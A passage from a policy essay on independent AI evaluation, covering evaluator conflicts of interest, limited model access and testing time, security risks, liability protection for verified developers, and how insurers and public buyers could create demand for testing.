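Joe Bak-Coleman was unconvinced. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust an environmental watchdog with similar links to oil companies. METR counts something as a conflict of interest if a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust its work materially less, and Bak-Coleman thinks many would.

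He also found gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026). Its check on employment misses people who recently left a company or have a job offer from one. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report, much like an auditor's fear of losing a client.

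The Forum could close the first two gaps by requiring more disclosure and a waiting period between jobs. But the field is small, and a long waiting period would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. The fear of losing access needs a different remedy, because an evaluator cannot guarantee its own access. A law giving approved evaluators a right to test would help, as would a rule requiring developers to give public reasons for dropping an evaluator.

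Evaluators from outside AI safety would have different conflicts of interest. Consultancies like Accenture depend less on any one evaluation, but many of them help clients install AI, so they also profit when it looks safe. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also have reason to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show their secrets to a competitor.

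### Access to models

An independent evaluator can still miss a danger if it has too little time or access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model before release. Many had to share a single connection with other testers, which limited how many questions they could ask. If three evaluators equally shared a connection that allowed 60 runs an hour, each would need about two months to complete the 30,000 runs needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 fault.

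Giving evaluators more access also creates security risks. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. If an evaluator held secrets from all the leading developers, a break-in there could be worse than a break-in at any one developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar concern about storing model details on federal systems.

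Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own computers. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried secure enclaves, protected environments where evaluators can run tests without removing the model or data. For the hospital's summariser, a few hundred records and the documentation may be enough. The British consortium's list of what each kind of test requires could save both sides a long negotiation.

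### Legal protection in return for verification

Governments can also reward testing by limiting tested companies' legal liability. Connecticut is due to try out independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems on the state's behalf. In some versions, a developer that passes gets protection from certain lawsuits. For example, a California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage.

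Such protection is most useful when courts are moderately strict. Suppose an untested product has a 2% chance of causing £10 million of damage, or £200,000 on average, and a £50,000 test would halve that chance.

| Share of the damage the developer expects to pay | Saving from the test alone | Saving from the test with full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 40% | £40,000 | £80,000 |
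| 80% | £80,000 | £160,000 |

Offering protection in exchange for testing changes the developer's decision only if it expects to pay between 25% and 50% of any damage. Below 25%, it skips the test even with the offer. Above 50%, it would take the test anyway, so the government would be giving protection unnecessarily.

Protection can also make products less safe after the test. Suppose a further £20,000 repair would halve the remaining 1% risk, preventing £50,000 of damage on average. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would make the repair, but a fully protected one would have no financial reason to, and its victims might get no compensation. A state could reduce these problems by letting courts presume that a verified developer was careful unless a victim proves otherwise, and by withdrawing the protection from any developer that hid evidence from the verifier.

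Legal protection may appeal especially to small developers, since one lawsuit could ruin them. It would encourage adoption less if the hospital still had to pay for its own mistakes. Connecticut could learn a great deal by recording whether verified products cause less harm and sell better than similar unverified ones.

### Insurers and public buyers

Insurers and large buyers can create demand for testing without a new law. techUK reports that insurers are considering assurance when they decide what to cover, investors are asking for evidence of it, and purchasing teams are beginning to put AI governance into contracts. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance, and it gives no figures for how common these practices are.

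Insurers have a reason to care about the underlying model as well as the product. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each pay £12,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance that their summariser will cause a £1 million loss. If the faults are unrelated, the insurer can expect to collect £12 million a year, pay about ten claims totalling £10 million, and have £2 million left for its costs. But if all the summarisers run on the same model, one fault in it could affect every hospital at once, and the insurer would owe £1 billion. The insurer might therefore demand a more thorough test of the model than any single hospital would pay for. It might also refuse to cover the risk, which would leave the hospitals uninsured and the model untested.

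Insurance covers only what the hospital or the developer might have to pay. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a bank, the bank cannot claim on the hospital's policy. Insurers will therefore probably ask for tests of reliability and security, but seldom for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Governments are also large customers. If British public hospitals bought only AI summarisers that had passed an independent test on ordinary wards, most developers would submit their products for testing, since few could afford to lose the NHS as a customer. Private hospitals could then use the results without paying for them. The NHS could pay for the test when a product looked promising, so that small developers weren't shut out.

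This approach would have much less effect on frontier developers, which sell worldwide and could manage without British government contracts. The American government is a more important customer and could require published test results as a condition of sale.

Public purchasing could also provide some of the missing evidence about adoption. The British government is considering using its £11 million fund to try out new forms of assurance alongside AI products in its AI Adoption Hubs. If the hubs at first showed test results only to randomly chosen firms, the government could learn whether those firms bought more AI and kept using it.
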